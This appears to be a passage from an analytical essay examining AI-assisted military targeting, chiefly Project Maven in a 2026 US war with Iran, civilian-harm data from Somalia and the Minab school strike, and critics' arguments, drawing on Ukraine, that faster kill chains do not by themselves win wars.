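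The system also includes large language models, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, though the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. In the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed official says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together that would be a fiftyfold increase, which is a very large claim, and the book attributes it to only one anonymous source.

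*Integrated AI* reports that Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, told The Register in March 2026 that targeting would normally take 2,000 intelligence officers and that "now that's 20". The Scarlet Dragon exercises produced the same two numbers. Wahlquist may have had separate evidence from Iran, but it seems more likely that he was restating the exercise result as a fact about war.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

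CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the count at 13,000 by the end of the first month.

Numbers this large make it hard to argue that Maven is only a demonstration. The tenfold comparison is weaker evidence, because CSIS gives no source for the earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, and the number of strikes in a day depends on aircraft, missiles and crews as well as software. The opening day of a war also makes any targeting system look better than it is, because the attacker chooses the date and can spend months preparing a list of fixed targets such as buildings and bases.

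The later pace fits this reading. After the first day, US forces struck about 12,000 targets in 27 days, or roughly 440 a day, less than half the opening rate. Maven had presumably not become slower, so commanders had either fewer targets worth hitting or fewer weapons. Brose's remark that years of Tomahawk production were used up in weeks suggests the second.

It is also unclear how many of the strikes depended on Maven. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. But he links this to a Reuters story dated 20 March, about a week before the count reached 13,000, so the story is unlikely to be the source of the figure. The Pentagon has not published the share of strikes that used Maven, the share of targets found after the war began, or the time from detection to firing. The record supports the claim that US forces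 with Maven could process and strike hundreds of targets a day for weeks, but it doesn't show how much Maven added to that rate.

The outcome counts against the strongest version of Boyd's idea, in which a faster side leaves its opponent unable to keep up. The bombing campaign was one of the fastest on record, and its first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son took over. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios, whose report O'Connor repeats. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively blockaded.

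The result does not show that AI made no difference to the war. Nobody can rerun the war without Maven, and several other things could explain how it turned out. Iran is large, it can close a strait that much of the world's oil passes through, and it has cheap drones it can launch from almost anywhere. Israel was also fighting, with its own systems. The aims of the war may have been out of reach for any bombing campaign, or Iran might have done far more damage if US forces had struck more slowly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders confused speed with victory, but one war can only illustrate that argument, not prove it. Comparing units or regions that used Maven with similar ones that didn't would give better evidence, and the Pentagon may well have the data.

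### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, but O'Connor reports that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI.

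Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be true. If an old database entry marked the building as a military site, Maven could have merged the data and ranked the weapons as designed, because the error would have entered before either step. But presenting stale intelligence on a clean map beside a list of available weapons may make people less likely to question it, and that would be partly a result of the software's design. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence, or who saw the warnings.

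Militaries made such mistakes before AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. The worry about Minab is that a force striking 1,000 targets in a day has little time to check each one. Even if only one target in 500 had been a mistake of this kind, there would have been two on the first day.

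### Somalia before and after Maven

The only attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians over time covers a much smaller war, in Somalia. *Maven's dawn*, Namir Shabibi's 2026 study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after Maven's algorithms arrived at a Somali airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

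| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. A system for finding targets faster should produce more strikes, but the higher share of strikes that harmed civilians is harder to reconcile with the promise of precision.

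But as Shabibi acknowledges, the study cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for a strike from near certainty that no civilians would be harmed to reasonable certainty. Officers further down the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Purkiss (2018), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before. Maven did not arrive until near the end of Trump's first year.

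The looser rules were in force for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven, but for all 24 months after it. If those rules tripled the monthly number of strikes and Maven had no effect, the two-year total would still rise by about 70 percent, by a rough calculation. The actual rise was about 140 percent. Maven may have contributed to the difference, but the other changes could also explain it, and the tripling is a figure for two countries combined. The study found no sign that Maven reduced harm but could not show that Maven increased it, so it is better evidence against Palantir's side than for its critics.

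A case from Syria shows one way the software could cause harm. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told NPR they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting it quickly did not help establish whether the people in it were fighters.

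### Unchecked assumptions and Palantir's reply

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". If AI copies the way militaries already work, he said, it can speed up that kind of error. He cares less about whether a person or a machine makes the decision than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Maven has a step for checking effects, but seeing that a bomb destroyed a building doesn't reveal who was inside. Lewis added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

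On 18 November 2026, Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians if war comes. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch*, published the same day, presented civilian protection as the company's new emphasis and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. In March, the company had defended its part in the kill chain as something it was "very, very proud" of, according to heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*.

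The new pitch could be right. Software that merges data could mark schools and hospitals on the map, show the age of each piece of intelligence and block a strike until someone updates the intelligence. Each of these features would slow strikes somewhat, which a customer who wants 1,000 targets a day may not accept. Palantir's statement gives no figures on civilian harm with and without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

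## Why critics doubt that speed wins wars

Critics of the speed argument now often cite the war with Iran, which went on after US forces had struck 13,000 targets. Most of their objections are older than the war. They say that hitting more targets does not achieve a war's aims, that speed leaves too little time for human judgement, that a faster force runs short of something else, and that opponents adapt. Some of these objections apply only to the simple claim that the faster side wins, while others also apply to Brose's full argument, which combines speed with numbers, a network that survives attack, and new ways of fighting.

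### What speed can do

A force that takes too long to fire misses moving targets and may lose its own guns before it can use them. A slow kill chain can also keep an army from attacking. Watling and Reynolds (2022), in *Ukraine at War*, found that Russian jamming was denying Ukraine a kill chain fast enough to destroy Russia's artillery. That artillery in turn kept Ukrainian troops from gathering for an attack.

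Two papers from US military institutes make larger claims. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, Annett (2026) expects differences in how well and how quickly each side makes decisions to be decisive. She argues that AI helps a side filter information and commit early, which leaves the opponent with fewer and more predictable responses. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, Watson argues that advantage is moving from weapons to the systems that decide when to use them. The same missile becomes more dangerous if its target has minutes to react instead of hours.

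Neither paper offers battlefield data, and both attach conditions to their claims about decisive speed, which puts them closer to the critics than those claims suggest. Watson wants militaries to govern their speed, and expects the side that can "decide faster without losing control" to win. Annett wants human authority to shift with the risk, so that a person approves each action when escalation is a danger and only supervises when tempo matters more.

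### More targets struck is not a war aim

A government usually fights to make another government do something or stop doing it. Destroying targets helps only if their loss leaves the opponent unable or unwilling to go on. A faster kill chain raises the number of strikes, but it doesn't help a commander judge which losses would have that effect, so a force can become much faster without getting any closer to winning.

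Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes this argument about Iran. He told O'Connor that US attention to the number of targets struck had displaced thinking about what the United States wanted to achieve. That number also doesn't account for targets the enemy later repairs. His best evidence is in Feldstein (2026), *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, which cites intelligence reports that Iran had regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

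Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asked what the thousand targets a day were meant to achieve. He said at the meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that ten might be enough if losing them would bring down the regime. He also said that in every US conflict, people ask for more targets about two weeks into the planned target list. AI makes that request much easier to meet, whether or not the extra targets matter. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the Iran campaign as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI's help.

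The best reply to these critics is that whether speed wins a war depends on the aim. If the aim is to stop an invasion, sinking the landing ships comes close to achieving it. US strikes on Iran also did much of the damage that strikes can do to a conventional military. The White House's breakdown, in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Shanahan said Iran gave up the conventional fight at the start because it knew it would lose, and turned to cheap drones and economic targets.

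Feldstein's objection is strong against the idea that bombing can make a government give in, but much weaker against Brose's main case, which is about stopping a Chinese invasion. It also applies to the passages where Brose expects speed to shatter an enemy's ability to keep up, and to the Army secretary's remark that the faster side "wins". Even if an invasion failed, the war might continue, because China could keep firing missiles or blockade Taiwan. Brose says little about that stage.

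### Less time for judgement

Someone has to judge whether a target is lawful and worth hitting, which takes time and requires seeing the alternatives. If a military uses AI to cut both the time and the alternatives, it will make more bad strikes, and some of them will damage its own cause.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how software can leave a commander with no alternatives to consider. This differs from the familiar problem of people trusting a computer too much. Suppose there are two trucks in a valley, a missile launcher and a fuel tanker. A commander who sees both and picks the wrong one because the software ranked it first has trusted the software too much. In the triage trap, the software shows only one truck, and the commander can only approve or reject that target. Telling the commander to be more sceptical does little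 good, so Talbert wants doctrine to require that software show competing explanations and other targets.

He also proposes that one person find the target and another authorise the strike, and that analysts record a first judgement before they see the software's confidence score. He wants the person authorising the strike to be able to say in one sentence why this target qualifies now. Talbert accepts that these steps require more time and staff, and he would relax some of them for missile defence, where seconds matter. His evidence for the trap is suggestive at best. For example, he cites the Patriot missile crews who helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but he concedes that those crews could see the conflicting information and gave it too little weight.

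Critics often estimate the time left for review, and some of these estimates are weak. Feldstein writes that officers have about seventy seconds per target, and Arquilla writes in Noema that a goal of 1,000 targets an hour would mean under four seconds per decision. Arquilla's figure assumes that one person reviews every target in turn. Feldstein's matches the Army's goal for a 20-person cell and isn't a record of what happened in Iran. Shanahan thinks the military had the Minab school site on a standing list before the war, so the failure there may have been that nobody repeated an old review.

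Reports from Israeli users of Lavender, an AI system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants, are better evidence because they describe what people did. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the Army War College quote him in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates in their clothes, and the pleased supervisor orders it to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect officers under similar pressure to approve decisions in bundles, defer to the AI, or change its settings without permission.

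They conclude that militaries will probably have to let machines make more of these decisions, because people slow the system down and then only pretend to control it. Talbert has much the same worry but wants to slow down selected steps. Which approach is better depends on how much delay a military can accept, and it can accept less when shooting down a missile than when bombing a building.

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, Sam White (2026), also of the Army War College, worries about software changing Boyd's loop in three stages. It first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, then forecasts the enemy's next move, and finally acts whenever its confidence passes a set threshold. He calls the result "predict-act", and some air defences already work this way. Orienting, though, is when a commander notices that the situation no longer fits the plan. A system trained on past behaviour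 may miss a new tactic, and an enemy who learns what triggers it can set it off on purpose. White would have commanders demand near-certainty before the system acts in a tense crisis and accept less when defending against fast attacks.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the most general version of the argument. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the launcher justifies risking the people nearby. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks as follows.

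| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They expect most combat tasks to fall outside the top left box. AI has improved greatly since 2020, and language models now help to rank targets and propose plans, so the line between prediction and judgement is harder to draw in practice, though someone still has to decide what a plan is for. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, goes further and claims that militaries cannot rely on AI for judgement at all. Better models could overturn that claim.

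Proponents can answer that automation gives people more time to think. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes and a missile takes 15 to reach it, so the commander has at most 15 minutes to decide. If staff spend 14 of those minutes copying data between systems, only one is left for the decision, whereas software that copies the data in one minute leaves 14. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the command uses the saved time for judgement instead of for more targets. Shanahan used to say that AI would give analysts time back. He now says he isn't sure, "because the pressure has become so intense to do more".

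The judgement objection applies to Brose's full argument. He wants a drone to recognise a launcher and send only its type and position, so the commander might not hear about the fuel tanker. The training, testing and clear limits he insists on would help, but they don't guarantee that the commander sees the alternatives.

### The bottleneck moves

A campaign can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. Once finding and choosing targets is no longer that step, better targeting software adds little, and forces may use up scarce weapons sooner with it.

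A force with 4,000 suitable weapons that struck 1,000 targets a day, using one weapon on each, would run out in four days, or in two if software doubled the pace. A factory delivering 20 new weapons a day would extend the slower campaign by about two hours. These numbers are invented, but one weapon per target is a fair simplification. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that US forces hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions.

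The real campaign ran into similar limits. Feldstein reports that the US military fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and used about half its stock of extended-range stealth cruise missiles. The White House gives the period for the 13,000 targets as 38 days, while O'Connor gives one month. The longer period would make the drop in pace after the first day even steeper.

Politics and coalitions can also be the slow step. O'Connor reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterms. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires when the software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. The strike comes late and fuel is wasted, even though one team was fast.

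But a force that uses up its weapons sooner may still be better off. Suppose the enemy has 4,000 launchers, each firing one missile a day until it is destroyed, and every strike destroys a launcher. At 1,000 strikes a day, the enemy fires about 8,000 missiles before its last launcher is gone. At 2,000 a day, it fires about 4,000, though both campaigns use the same 4,000 weapons. If the enemy has 8,000 launchers, however, 4,000 are still firing when those weapons run out, whichever pace the force chose. Speed therefore helps most when a force already has enough weapons for the targets that matter.

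Brose would agree with nearly all of this. He called for large numbers of cheap weapons in 2020, and by 2026 production was his main subject. The objection therefore applies to a simplified version of his argument, and to any military that buys the software first and delays buying the weapons.

### Opponents adapt

A fast kill chain helps against targets that the attacker can find, recognise and reach. Opponents who know this will hide, disperse, jam communications, use decoys, or build fast kill chains of their own, so any advantage from speed may be temporary. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem.

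Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces, and the side that fell for them lost about half its strength. His other example is only an anecdote, from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was watching a hotel's cameras and lost a man who left by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise and using no technology. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage and noticing how he walked.

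Feldstein himself gives the best reply, at least for large systems like Maven. In a Lawfare podcast by Klonick, Feldstein and Patja (2026), he argues that AI targeting will spread slowly because it needs surveillance, data links, software and strike forces that take decades and billions to build. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay similarly credits decades of investment and experience for the American ability to use AI in war. A ten-year lead would be valuable even if it didn't last. But Russia's cheap drones have shown that an opponent can strike quickly over short distances without copying Maven.

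If both sides do become fast, a crisis could escalate out of control. White compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to each other wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. A sensor fault might set off a similar chain of reactions between two militaries with automated responses. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several possible risks, and notes that this may change as militaries gain experience. The danger is still hypothetical, but it bears on Brose's plan to place forces close to China, because forces that must fire early or lose their chance give both sides a reason to fire first.

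### Fast strikes in Ukraine

Russia has used both fast and slow kill chains against Ukraine, so the war is a useful test of whether speed wins. Russian units routinely struck Ukrainian forces within minutes at Debaltseve and Donetsk Airport in 2014 and 2015, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Strikes like these impressed Brose, and Ukraine lost both places.

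When Russia invaded on a much larger scale in 2022, it could not repeat this. CEPA's *Adaptation Under Fire* cites Russian sources who reported frequent delays of up to four hours for artillery missions. Russia had too few drones and satellites, and its communications often broke down. From 2023 it sent large numbers of drones to its ground units, including cheap ones that find a target and crash into it. Because these drones are both sensor and weapon, almost the only delay between detection and attack is the time the operator takes to decide and the drone takes to reach the target.

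Kaushal and Cranny-Evans judge that Russia's original theory, that front-line forces could rapidly close kill chains, was "found wanting". That judgement alone doesn't show that speed fails to win wars, because Russia's kill chains in 2022 were often too slow. The years since are a better test. Russia's strikes became faster, more accurate and far more numerous, yet Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that it is still struggling to turn them into decisive breakthroughs.

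Critics seem to doubt that speed wins wars mainly because fast strikes are better at stopping an advance than at supporting one. To break through, an army has to gather vehicles and troops in one place, where drones quickly find them. Ukraine also spread its forces into small, mobile groups, which made Russian strikes less effective. The front now consists of scattered, thinly held positions, with Russian and Ukrainian troops mixed together and drones from both sides hunting them. Soviet theorists of the 1980s, to whom Brose traces the idea of the fast network, had already predicted that precision weapons would force armies to disperse. In 1990 the American analyst Lester Grau summed up their forecast as heavy attrition with no safe areas.

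A weapon's advantage can fade quickly. According to figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI, published in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, nearly 70 percent of Ukraine's GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets in 2022. The share fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, as Russian air defences adjusted. However quickly crews fired them, 4,000 rockets would produce about 2,800 hits at the 2022 rate and about 320 at the 2025 rate.

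The stalemate has since loosened somewhat. In *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and a New Phase of the War*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Barros and Stepanenko (2026) report that Russia's average advance fell from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, and that Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres in April. They attribute this to Ukraine's strikes on the system of drones, artillery and defences that protects the Russian front, along with better drones and a limited return of armoured vehicles. They describe large-scale manoeuvre as "extremely difficult, but not impossible". If they are right, Ukraine gained ground by breaking Russia's kill chain while keeping its own, which is how Sukman read Brose. Ukraine also needed huge numbers of drones. Feldstein reports that it made 3 million in 2025 and plans to make more than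 7 million in 2026.

The war in Ukraine therefore counts against the idea that fast strikes bring quick victory, but it gives some support to Brose's more modest goal of denial. An invasion of Taiwan might suit the defender even better, because landing ships in open water can't hide the way soldiers can in a line of trees. But American and Taiwanese forces would depend on airfields and ports that can't be hidden or moved, and China can also strike quickly.
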